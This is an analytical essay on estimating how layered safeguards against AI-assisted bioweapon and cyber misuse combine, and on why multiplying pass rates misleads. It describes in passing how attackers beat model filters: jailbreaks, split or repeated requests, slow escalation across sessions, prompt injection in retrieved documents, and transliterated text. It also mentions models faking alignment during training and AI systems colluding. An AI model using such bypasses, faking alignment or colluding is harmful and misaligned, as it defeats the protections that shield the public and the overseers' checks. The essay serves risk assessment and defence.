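# Estimating how much stacked barriers reduce the risk of AI misuse

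## Four barriers and the calculation that chains them

A chained estimate expresses the combined effect of several safeguards as one number. An analyst multiplies the chances of getting past each safeguard and treats the product as the chance of getting past all of them. Safety engineers have made this kind of calculation for nuclear plants for decades. More recently, researchers have tried the method on the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), in which someone uses a capable model, such as those behind popular chatbots, to help build a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack.

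To stop such a person, AI developers rely on defence in depth, which means placing several safeguards one behind another so that each can catch what the others miss. They do not claim that any one safeguard will be enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sets out this approach for biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It wants safeguards that fail independently, but it makes no claim about which combination works best, because researchers are still working out how to test that. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that unless someone measures risk itself, nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. A chained estimate is one way to try to meet that objection.

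### The barriers, in the order an attacker meets them

A person who hopes to use an AI model to make a dangerous pathogen faces four barriers, which many authors call "layers": refusals, account enforcement, supplier screening and policing.

The AI developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, partly by showing it examples of good refusals and partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Developers commonly back this up with classifiers, separate programs that score what the user types and what the model writes, and block whatever looks dangerous. This barrier stops only the request, so the user still has the account and can rephrase, try a trick prompt (a "jailbreak"), or split the question into steps that each look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards on specialised biological and chemical AI tools tend to lag behind those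 on general-purpose models.

The same company also runs account enforcement, which targets the user. Staff and software look for patterns over time, and can notice someone collecting weapons-related information piece by piece even if no single prompt trips a filter. The company can then ban the account, which blocks all its later requests, suspicious or not. A ban achieves less if the person can easily return under another name, so several proposals add identity checks. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests asking for something like a passport before giving access to a model with advanced biological knowledge, to make second accounts hard to get and prosecution possible. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that research institutions would vouch for their own staff. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity verification as experimental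 or proposed, and warned that stolen identities could defeat it.

Supplier screening happens outside the AI industry. Most ways of making a modified pathogen use synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call this step a key choke point in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The Institute for Progress points out in *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that an order includes both what the customer wants and who the customer is. The company can therefore compare the sequence with a database of known pathogens and check that the buyer is a plausible scientist. If either check fails, the company does not ship. But the buyer remains free, keeps whatever the model has already explained, and can go to another supplier.

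Police forces, intelligence services and prosecutors run the last barrier. When they stop a person or group, they end the current attempt and probably prevent the next one. Policing comes last in the chain mostly for convenience. A tip from a DNA company or an AI developer can start an investigation at any stage, so some police successes will depend on alerts from earlier barriers.

No single body oversees these barriers. Participants at a 2025 roundtable, whose views appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), complained that responsibility is scattered across agencies, jurisdictions and private firms. There are also obstacles beyond these four. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky biology tasks, lists refusals alongside DNA screening, institutional biosafety oversight and the practical difficulty of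 making a weapon. Someone who gets past the four barriers may still fail in the laboratory.

### Multiplying the pass rates

The interdiction probability of a barrier is the chance that it stops an attempt that reaches it. The pass rate is the share of those attempts that get through, which is one minus the interdiction probability. A barrier with an interdiction probability of 82% has a pass rate of 18%.

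The following rates are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Barrier | Who runs it | What it stops | Pass rate | Left out of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | AI developer | A request | 18% | 1,800 |
| Account enforcement | AI developer | A user of the service | 45% | 810 |
| Supplier screening | DNA synthesis companies | An order | 27% | 219 |
| Policing | Police, intelligence services, prosecutors | A person or group | 72% | 157 |

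Writing $p_1$ to $p_4$ for the four pass rates, the chained estimate is

$$P(\text{pass all four}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 = 0.18 \times 0.45 \times 0.27 \times 0.72 \approx 0.016$$

So 1.6% of attempts get through, and the chain seems to stop 98.4%. No barrier in the table comes close to that alone. This makes the method attractive, but it is also a reason for caution, because a product of ordinary probabilities shrinks very fast. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example with ten AI safety techniques. If each has a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are assumed to be independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion.

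The same formula appears across AI security. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors. *CivicShield* (2026) calculates a bypass rate of 0.045% for a government chatbot with several filters, against more than 90% for a single filter, and labels the figure an idealised best case. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an illustrative case in which a user types instructions meant to override an assistant's rules. The model refuses 60% of the time, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter 50%, which cuts the attack's success rate from 40% with the model alone to 6% with all three. But when the hostile instructions are inside a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier misses most of them, and adding it only lowers the success rate from 80%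 to 76%. A pass rate therefore always depends on both the barrier and the kind of attack, and an average over all kinds may not be accurate for any of them.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one attempt. The table treats an attempt as one person's whole effort, from the opening question to the finished weapon. Measurements tend to use smaller units, such as requests for refusals, accounts for bans, and orders for suppliers. Mixing these units with whole attempts can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the 18% is a rate per request, the attacker can send ten requests, and one good answer is enough. If the requests succeed or fail independently, the attacker gets past the refusals with a probability of $1 - 0.82^{10}$, or about 86%. Using 86% in the chain instead of 18% raises the share getting through from 1.6% to 7.5%, even though the barriers are the same.

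### The exact rule

The simple product is a special case. The rule that always holds is

$$P(\text{pass all}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \times P(A_4 \mid A_1, A_2, A_3)$$

where $A_1$ stands for getting past the refusals, $A_2$ for getting past account enforcement, and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". Each pass rate has to be the rate among attempts that have already beaten every earlier barrier. Murray and colleagues apply this rule to the steps of a cyberattack (steps the attacker must complete, where this chain has barriers the attacker must get past), and so they ask their experts how likely each step is given success in the one before.

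A later barrier's pass rate is by definition conditional, because only people who got past the earlier barriers reach it. But someone testing a DNA company's screening will usually send it test orders directly, without first having to fool an AI model and keep an account open. That gives a standalone rate. Analysts can multiply standalone rates only if they equal the conditional ones, which requires the barriers to be independent, meaning that getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past another.

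Suppose account enforcement lets through 45% of all attackers, as in the table, but 80% of those who can get past the refusals. With the other rates unchanged, the share passing all four barriers becomes 2.8%, so using the 45% rate would underestimate it. The 45% rate could also produce an overestimate. If getting past the refusals takes a long string of odd prompts that draws the monitoring team's attention, the conditional rate might be 20%, and the result 0.7%. Underestimates are probably more common with real attackers, since skill at one barrier tends to carry over to the next.

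Without assuming independence, the standalone pass rates give only loose bounds on the share of attempts that pass every barrier. That share cannot exceed the lowest pass rate, because an attempt that passes every barrier has passed the strictest one. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered controls on generative AI, includes a proof of this bound and uses the much smaller product only for the independent case. In the running example the bound is 18%, and the four rates are also consistent with no attempt getting through. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 18%, and choosing 1.6% within that range rests entirely on the assumption of independence.

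### Three meanings of "risk reduction"

Even if the 98.4% were right, it would be the share of attempts stopped, which people easily mistake for the share of risk removed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the product of how often someone starts an attack, how likely the whole sequence is to succeed, and how much harm follows. They also separate the baseline risk, which would exist without AI, from the marginal risk that AI adds. A safeguard can affect the number of attempts, the total risk and the marginal risk very differently.

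Another invented example shows the difference between them. With suppliers and police working as usual but no safeguards on the AI model, the expected harm is 100 units a year. Of these, 60 would occur even if AI did not exist, and AI adds the other 40. The developer then introduces refusals and account enforcement, which at the pass rates in the table together let through 8.1% of AI-assisted attempts. Anyone these safeguards stop carries on without AI.

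- **Attempts stopped:** 92%.
- **AI-caused added risk removed:** also 92%, if the attackers who slip through are as dangerous as the rest. But suppose they are the capable ones, and account for half of the added harm. Then the safeguards remove 20 units out of 40, or 50%.
- **Total risk removed:** those same 20 units out of 100, or 20%.

All three figures describe the same safeguards in the same year. The share of attempts stopped is the easiest to inflate, because it counts everyone equally. A filter that turns away thousands of curious teenagers will have a high stop rate even if it doesn't reduce the danger from a trained microbiologist.

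Supplier screening and policing complicate the comparison because they also catch people who never used an AI model. Better DNA screening could reduce the 60 units of baseline harm as well as the 40 that AI adds, and in principle could remove more harm than AI adds. Most of that benefit would be left out of a figure for the reduction in AI-caused risk. A figure for the reduction in total risk would include it as an effect of the whole system, but wouldn't show how well the AI safeguards had worked.

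### Why the residual tells more

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all barriers in place. In a chained estimate, it depends directly on the share of attempts that get through. If that share doubles while the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, the expected harm doubles too. This doubling is easy to miss when looking at the share stopped, because a fall from 98% to 96% seems small even though it raises the number of successes per 1,000 attempts from 20 to 40.

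The same thing happens when analysts ask whether another barrier is worth having. Each added barrier can stop only the attacks that the others miss, so it adds less and less to the share stopped, which *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* describes as diminishing returns. In the running example, policing prevents 28% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it looks hardly worth adding because it raises the share stopped only from 97.8% to 98.4%.

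Errors in the inputs are similarly hard to see in the share stopped. If each of the four pass rates is a tenth higher than the analyst believed (19.8% instead of 18%, for example), the share stopped drops only from 98.4% to 97.7%, but the number of successes rises by 46%.

Finally, a small residual has to hold up against many attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the formula for the chance of at least one success. With $r$ for the share that gets through and $N$ for the number of attempts, it is

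$$L = 1 - (1 - r)^N$$

provided that the attempts do not influence one another. At the running example's 1.6%, ten attempts carry a 15% chance that at least one gets past every barrier. By the 44th attempt the chance is slightly better than even, and after a hundred it is about 80%.

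## Correlated barriers and attackers who adapt

The 1.6% residual in the running example is calculated as if all attempts were alike. But attackers differ, and whatever helps an attacker fool an AI model (scientific training, patience, money, practice at hiding online) probably also helps them keep an account open and place a plausible order for DNA. Splitting the attackers into just two groups changes the estimate a great deal.

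### Novices and skilled attackers

Suppose novices make 90% of the attempts. They get past the refusals 10% of the time, account enforcement 40%, supplier screening 20% and policing 70%. Skilled attackers make the other 10% of attempts and get past each barrier 90% of the time. The average pass rates are still those of the running example: 18% for the refusals (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%), 45% for account enforcement, 27% for supplier screening and 72% for policing. An analyst who tested each barrier separately on this mix of attackers would measure these averages and have no reason to suspect two groups.

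Inside each group the barriers are independent, so multiplying works there. It gives 0.56% for novices and 65.6% for skilled attackers. Out of 10,000 attempts:

| After this barrier | Novices left | Skilled attackers left | Total left | Pass rate among those who reached it | Skilled share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | – | 10% |
| Refusals and classifiers | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 18% | 50% |
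| Account enforcement | 360 | 810 | 1,170 | 65% | 69% |
| Supplier screening | 72 | 729 | 801 | 68% | 91% |
| Policing | 50.4 | 656.1 | 706.5 | 88% | 93% |

In total, 7.1% of attempts succeed, about four and a half times the chained estimate, and skilled attackers account for 93% of the successes. The discrepancy starts with the refusals, which stop most novices but hardly any skilled attackers, so equal numbers of each reach account enforcement. That barrier lets through 45% of attackers in general but 65% of those who reach it. By the time the police get involved, nine out of ten of the remaining attackers are skilled.

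The product is also a poor guide to where money should go. If the AI company, the suppliers and the police all halve the novices' pass rates, the chained estimate falls about sixfold, from 1.6% to 0.27%. The true share falls only from 7.1% to 6.6%, because novices account for few of the successes. If instead DNA suppliers alone improve, and only against skilled attackers, whose pass rate there falls from 90% to 45%, the chained estimate falls only from 1.6% to 1.3%, while the true share falls from 7.1% to 3.8%.

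For the same reason, extra barriers help less than the chained estimate predicts. A fifth barrier that works like the refusals would let through 10% of novices and 90% of skilled attackers, or 18% on average. It would remove only 16% of the remaining successes, not the 82% that the average implies. The true success rate would then be 21 times the chained estimate, up from four and a half times with four barriers.

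### Why separately built barriers fail together

Reliability engineers met this problem in software in the 1980s. For some critical systems, several teams each write a version of the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on the output. The teams work separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why working separately doesn't ensure that they will.

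For each input $x$, they define an intensity $\theta(x)$, the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose program would get that input wrong. Pick two programs at random, and the chance that both fail on input $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs that come up in use, this gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ means the average. The first term is the simple product. The second is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another, and it cannot be negative. So the product is right only if every input is equally difficult (leaving aside inputs that never occur), and in every other case it is too low.

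Multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate how often programs fail together. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs on average. Multiplying the rates predicts that both will fail on one input in 10,000. But if all the failures fall on a difficult 2% of inputs, where half of all programmers make a mistake, the true rate is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 200. The programs fail together because the same inputs are hard for all the programmers, even though none of them copied another.

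The same reasoning applies to misuse, with attackers in place of inputs and barriers in place of programs. Even if the staff of an AI company and of a DNA supplier have never spoken to each other, a skilled attacker is still hard for both to stop.

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from the same pool of programmers, whereas a refusal and a police investigation have little in common. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams deliberately develop by different methods. What is difficult for one method may then be easy for another, and, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, everything depends on a covariance. For two barriers with average pass rates $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$,

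$$P(\text{pass both}) = \bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a given attacker's chances at each barrier. The covariance is positive if attackers who do well at one barrier tend to do well at the other, and negative if they tend to do badly there. For refusals and account enforcement in the two-group example, the product is 8.1% and the covariance 3.6%, which add up to the 11.7% in the table. To bring in more barriers, the analyst treats those already passed as a single barrier and repeats the step. Supplier screening gives 11.7% × 27%, plus a covariance of 4.85%, for 8.01%. Policing gives 8.01% × 72%, plus 1.30%, for 7.07%.

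Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and Littlewood and Miller point out that versions could in theory do better than independent ones. This might happen with AI safeguards if attackers fall into two equal groups. The first group sends the model many trick prompts and gets past the refusals 90% of the time, but is so conspicuous that only 10% keep their accounts. The second group asks a few careful questions, gets an answer 10% of the time, and 90% keep their accounts. Each barrier lets through 50% on average, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but only 9% of each group gets past both barriers.

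This theory was developed for accidents, whereas attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that a probabilistic approach is valid for security too, and that some of the basic insights carry over. Surely one of these is that nobody should take independence for granted. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, review the software research and conclude that the assumption of independent failures is not tenable. They find that using several different versions clearly helps, but that it remains difficult to work out how reliable any particular system is. Software engineers can at least run two programs on the same inputs and count how often both fail, but few people can run a similar test on an AI company's account bans and a police force.

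### Limits when nobody knows the covariance

The first section put the true share somewhere between 0% and 18% when nobody knows how the barriers depend on one another. The general form of those limits is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{pass all}) \;\le\; \min_i\, p_i$$

Reaching the upper limit would require everyone who fools the AI model to get past every other barrier too. The lower limit applies if the barriers overlap as little as possible in the attempts they stop. The four interdiction probabilities add up to 238%, well over 100%, so together the barriers could stop every attempt, and the lower limit is zero. For example, policing alone stops 28% of attempts, and in principle those could include all of the 18% that get past the refusals.

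A range from 0% to 18% is wide, and it always will be for strong barriers. With weak barriers, the lower limit can be above 0%. If three barriers stop 20% of attempts each, at least 40% get through, however the failures overlap. But joint data on even one pair of strong barriers would narrow the range. If someone tracked the same attempts through refusals and account enforcement and found that 11.7% passed both, the upper limit for the whole chain would fall from 18% to 11.7%, with no assumption about suppliers or police.

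The limits hold only if all four rates describe the same set of attempts and stay constant, but attackers who adapt can change the rates.

### Shared weaknesses in AI safeguards

In the two-group example, only the attacker's skill links the barriers. Barriers can also share a weakness, so that a novice who happens to find the right trick gets past several at once. Darapaneni and colleagues name three ways the filters around a language model can share a weakness.

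- **Same model family.** Some companies use a second model as a judge of what the first one writes. If both come from the same family, an input that fools one will tend to fool the other.
- **Same blind spot in language.** A request in Telugu written in Latin letters may confuse the filter on incoming messages, and then the filter on outgoing answers as well. Miss rates that a company measured in English don't apply.
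- **A path between separated parts.** In one design, a model with no permissions reads untrusted documents and passes a summary to a model that can act. An attacker who gets instructions through in that summary has defeated the separation, and what looked like several barriers is now one.

They still think the multiplication is worth doing, because it shows which attacks only one barrier can stop. In their illustrative model, a request for documents the user has no right to see gets past the model, the input filter and the output filter every time, and only access control on the documents stops it. A product of average rates would hide this reliance on a single barrier.

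In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai take up the same question for a different kind of safeguard, alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training an AI system so that it does not itself cause harm. They leave out monitoring and governance. In their example, ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they coincide perfectly, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

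To find out where real techniques fall between those extremes, Dung and Mai judge each of seven techniques against each of seven conditions that could make it fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals, several AI systems colluding, and a developer unwilling to accept the cost of a safer method. Three of the cheaper techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers human raters prefer. Another uses AI raters, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three depend on the same general training process and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

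Dung and Mai find that debate and representation engineering make a better pair. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, while in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Almost none of the conditions that would make one technique fail would also make the other fail. The exception is when a model draws the wrong lessons from its alignment training, which threatens six of the seven techniques. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers can combine the two.

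Dung and Mai's table can't be used to calculate a covariance, because its entries are judgements about whether a technique is vulnerable at all, not estimates of how often each condition will arise. They call the whole analysis exploratory. It also has little overlap with misuse, although companies do use human feedback to train models to refuse. Their advice on priorities still applies. They would often put research effort into a technique that fails in conditions where few others do, ahead of a more dependable one that fails when everything else does. The two-group example supports the same advice, since better supplier screening against skilled attackers did more good than better screening of novices at all four barriers.

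### Testing a correction for correlation

Some analysts keep the product and adjust it by a correlation factor. *CivicShield* does this for a government chatbot, and the attempt is worth checking in detail because its results look like cautious, usable numbers. Take an attacker who leads the chatbot step by step towards a harmful answer. The paper estimates, from the literature, that such attacks get past a filter that judges the meaning of messages 30% of the time, a tracker that adds up suspicion over a conversation 15%, an anomaly detector 20% and human reviewers 5%. The product of the four is the 0.045% that the paper labels an idealised best case. To allow for correlated failure, it then uses

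$$P_{\text{correlated}} = P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho} \times P_{\text{worst layer}}^{\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (completely correlated). The paper calls this a heuristic and never says which layer is the "worst". It could mean the leakiest, at 30%, or perhaps the one that sets the upper limit, at 5%. Neither choice reproduces the published results:

| $\rho$ | Published | "Worst" is the 30% layer | "Worst" is the 5% layer |
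|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.47% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The 8.2% is impossible given the paper's inputs. If human reviewers let through 5% of attacks, at most 5% can pass all four layers, whatever the correlation. The other two figures cannot have come from the formula, because even for a layer that stopped nothing, it would give only 0.45% at $\rho = 0.3$ and 2.1% at $\rho = 0.5$.

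If the formula's worst layer is the leakiest, the result exceeds the 5% limit once $\rho$ passes about 0.72 and reaches 30% at complete correlation. If it is the strictest layer, the result stays within the limit, but $\rho$ only sets a position between two numbers and isn't a correlation anyone could measure. The ordinary correlation coefficient between failures of a 30% layer and a 5% layer cannot exceed 0.35, because the second must stop most of the attacks that pass the first. Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, since the chance of a shared failure varies with the input.

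*CivicShield* also offers a formula for the most that dependence between two layers can add to the share of attacks that pass both, based on how much the layers' views of a message overlap. The formula fails when two identical layers each let through the same 10% of attacks. Their views overlap completely and 10% of attacks pass both, but the formula allows at most 1.1%.

The paper's simulation is more informative than its theory. It ran simplified versions of four automated layers on 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. On its own, the filter for meaning caught 295 requests (70.9%) and the anomaly detector caught 70 (16.8%). All the layers together caught 296 (71.2%). Of the 121 requests that got past the filter, the detector caught one. If the two had been independent, it would have caught about 20. The paper describes the detector as working independently of the filter's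 message-by-message analysis, but both rely on the same numerical representation of the text, so a request that looks harmless in that representation gets past both. The layers were toy versions and the requests were fixed, but it is rare for anyone to put the same attempts through two barriers and publish enough to compare the failures.

### Trying again

So far we have assumed that each attacker makes one attempt with fixed chances of success. In practice, attackers can respond to a barrier by trying again, looking for another way in, or changing their timing or target.

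An attacker's simplest response to a barrier is to try again. The first section calculated that a pass rate of 18% per request becomes 86% over ten requests, assuming that the requests are independent, that one good answer is enough, and that nothing ends the run. The requests aren't independent if attackers differ in skill. Suppose the two groups' pass rates at the refusals apply to each request, so that novices succeed 10% of the time and skilled attackers 90%. After ten tries, 65% of novices and practically all skilled attackers have an answer, or 69% of attackers overall. This is less than 86% because someone whose first request fails is probably a novice, whose next request will probably fail too. In the extreme case, where 18% of people always succeed and the rest never do, the overall rate is still 18% after ten tries.

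Retrying mostly benefits novices, because skilled attackers hardly need it. With ten tries at the refusals and one at each later barrier, skilled attackers' successes rise from 656 to 729 per 10,000 attempts, while novices' rise from 50 to 328. The overall success rate rises from 7.1% to 10.6%. When attackers can retry without penalty, refusals do little to separate novices from skilled attackers, and the later barriers face far more novices.

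The other condition is that nothing ends the run of attempts, but an account ban can. If every refused request carries a 10% chance of a permanent ban, ten independent tries at 18% each succeed 65% of the time, compared with 86% without bans. With a 20% chance of a ban the figure is 52%, with a 50% chance it is 31%, and if the first refusal always leads to a ban it is 18%. The same refusals can have a pass rate anywhere from 18% to 86%, depending on how the company handles accounts, and an analyst can't tell which by testing the model alone. The analyst also has to avoid counting bans twice, first as a limit on retries and then as a separate barrier with a pass rate of 45%. If a banned user can open a new account in five minutes, bans do little to limit retries.

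Other barriers allow retries too. A buyer whose order one DNA company rejects can try a second and a third. If the companies decide independently and each order has a 27% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is 61%. If they all run the same software against the same database, the chance stays at 27%, because a sequence that fails at one company fails at them all. Correlation therefore helps the defender when an attacker needs to get past only one of several barriers, although it is dangerous when the attacker must pass them all.

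Combining ten requests with three suppliers raises the chained estimate from 1.6% to 17%, assuming everything is independent and refusals don't trigger bans. The upper limit also rises, from 18% to 45%, because account enforcement is now the strictest barrier.

None of this allows for an attacker who learns from each refusal what to avoid, and so does better on the tenth try than on the first. *CivicShield* cites an experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. A pass rate measured on a fixed list of harmful requests therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't adapt, and may be badly wrong for one who does. *CivicShield* describes a patient attacker as the hardest case for its own design. This attacker uses several sessions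 to find out what triggers the filters, then opens a fresh session with ten innocent messages, moves gradually towards the subject over the next fifteen, and asks for the harmful material only in the last five.

### Switching routes

Attackers can also go around a barrier. Suppose someone has three routes to the same weapon, with success chances of 2% on route A, 5% on route B and 20% on route C. If they know this, they take C, and the risk from them is 20%. If defenders cut C's success chance to 5%, the risk falls to 5%. Cutting it further, to 1%, doesn't reduce the risk from this attacker any more, because they switch to B. To bring the risk below 5%, defenders have to lower the success chances of both B and C.

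How much this matters depends on what the attacker knows and can do. Someone who picks a route at random has a 9% chance of success at the start, 4% when the chance of success through C is cut to 5%, and 2.7% when it is cut to 1%, so the extra work on C still lowers the risk. It also helps against someone with time to try all three routes. If the routes are independent, that attacker's overall chance falls from 26% to 12% and then to 8%. Some attackers will be committed to C because it is the only route they understand, and the extra work helps against them too. Terrorism analysts disagree about how closely real groups resemble the attacker who always finds the best option.

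A chained estimate usually covers only the route through all four barriers, and it doesn't show when another route matters more. In the running example, a would-be attacker who finds an equally capable AI model without safeguards, and can run it privately, faces only supplier screening and policing, whose pass rates multiply to 19%. The company behind the well-guarded model could reduce its refusal pass rate from 18% to 1%, and publish a chained estimate of 0.09%, without affecting this person. The stronger safeguards would still be worth having against people who can't find or run the other model.

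### When the product is too pessimistic

Several mechanisms work in the defender's favour, and a product of standalone pass rates misses these as well.

A barrier that fails to stop an attempt can still make the next barrier stronger. In the *CivicShield* simulation, the automated layers blocked 29% of attacks and flagged another 44% without blocking them. In the full design, a flag leads other models to check the answer and human staff to review the conversation. The simulation did not include those later checks, so it is unknown how many of the flagged attacks they would catch, but the flags would at least show which conversations to examine. The same can happen further along the chain. Suppose that people who get past the AI company and the supplier often leave signs of suspicious activity, such as a warning on their account or a query about an order, and that these reports reach the police.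 If the police then let through 40% of those who reach them instead of 72%, the chained estimate falls from 1.6% to 0.9%.

Persistence can also make an attacker easier to detect. *CivicShield* tested 40 scripted conversations that escalated step by step, and the layers detected all of them, on average at the fifth of about twelve messages, before the openly harmful request. The author wrote the scripts, which did not react to the defences, so the perfect score is weak evidence about real attackers. The mechanism is still plausible, because each extra message gives the attacker another chance to succeed but also gives the monitor more evidence. Which of the two grows faster depends on the monitoring. Shutting down a session after a set number of violations, as *CivicShield* proposes, favours the defender, provided the attacker can't start again with a clean record.

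The product does not include deterrence. Some people will never try because they expect to fail or go to prison. This reduces the number of attempts, but an analyst will miss the reduction if the model uses an attack frequency from before the barriers existed. Deterrence can also raise the pass rate while reducing the number of successes. Suppose that 5,000 of the 9,000 novices in the two-group example are deterred. Successes fall from 706 to 678, but the share of attempts that succeed rises from 7.1% to 13.6%, because most of the people who would have failed no longer try. Deterring 500 skilled attackers instead would help far more, reducing successes from 706 to 378.

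These effects can make the product too high, but only if they outweigh the advantage skilled attackers have at the other barriers. Suppose the first three barriers work as before, but skilled attackers attract more police attention than novices, perhaps because they need money, equipment and accomplices. If their pass rate at policing drops from 90% to 30%, the true share of successes falls to 2.7%, while the product of the new averages is 1.4%. The product is too high only if the police stop more than about 88% of the skilled attackers who reach them, compared with 30% of the novices.

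## Expert forecasts of biological and cyber misuse

Nobody has tracked real attackers through several barriers and counted how many passed them all, so an analyst who wants a number usually has to ask experts. The analyst can ask them to forecast the final outcome, such as the chance of an epidemic with and without the barriers, in which case the experts have to allow for correlated failure in their forecasts. Or the analyst can split an attack into steps, ask how likely each step is to succeed, and multiply the answers. This second method leaves out correlated failure unless the analyst builds it into the questions or the formula.

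### An epidemic with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, about the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, calls it the largest on how experts think language models might enable the use of bioweapons. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

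Participants estimated how likely it is that humans will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They answered first without conditions, then assuming that AI had reached various capabilities or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
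| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row cover two of the four barriers in the running example. Under the first, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights private, so that nobody can run a copy without the protections. Under the second, major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The experts also considered a milder case, in which AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They forecast that the two measures together would bring the risk back close to the baseline in that case too.

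In the more severe case, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline and the safeguards take away 0.85. They therefore remove about 89% of the added risk:

$$\frac{1.25 - 0.4}{1.25 - 0.3} \approx 89\%$$

The total risk, however, falls only from 1.25% to 0.4%, which is a reduction of 68%.

Both percentages are uncertain. If the institute rounded the 0.3% and the 0.4% to one decimal place, the share of added risk removed could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. The 89% also assumes that DNA screening does not change the baseline. If screening cuts the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, then half of the remaining 0.4% is due to AI, and the safeguards have removed 79% of the added risk. Finally, both percentages come from differences between medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next.

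### Testing whether two safeguards multiply

The 0.4% forecast is for both measures together. To find out whether the experts expected the measures to fail independently, an analyst would compare it with their forecasts for each measure alone, though that comparison is not entirely straightforward.

A hypothetical expert might agree with the medians above and forecast 0.6% with model safeguards alone and 0.6% with DNA screening alone. Each measure alone then leaves 0.3 of the 0.95 percentage points of added risk, or 32%. If the measures are independent, both together should leave 10% of the added risk, for a total of 0.4%. This matches the expert's forecast for both measures, so the expert seems to believe they are independent. The result is different when the calculation uses total risk. Each measure alone leaves 0.6 of the 1.25 percentage points, or 48%, so both together should leave 23%,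 for a total of 0.29%. The expert's 0.4% is well above that, so it now looks like a prediction of correlated failure.

The same answers can therefore pass or fail the test, depending on which risk the analyst multiplies. Added risk is the right choice for refusals, but neither calculation quite fits screening, because screening also stops people who never used AI. The analyst would need to know how each expert divides the risk between attackers who use AI and other sources, perhaps including laboratory accidents.

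The test also has to use each expert's own answers. Suppose three experts think two measures work independently but disagree about how well each one works. They expect model safeguards alone to leave 20%, 50% and 80% of the added risk, and screening alone to leave 80%, 50% and 20%. Their forecasts for both together are then 16%, 25% and 16%, with a median of 16%. The product of the two single-measure medians is 25%. An analyst who compared only medians would wrongly conclude that the experts expect the measures to reinforce each other.

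A forecast that assumes a safeguard is in place doesn't necessarily isolate the safeguard's effect. An expert who imagines every major economy requiring DNA screening may also imagine governments that take bioterrorism more seriously in general, with better-funded police. Those other changes could account for some of the fall to 0.4%.

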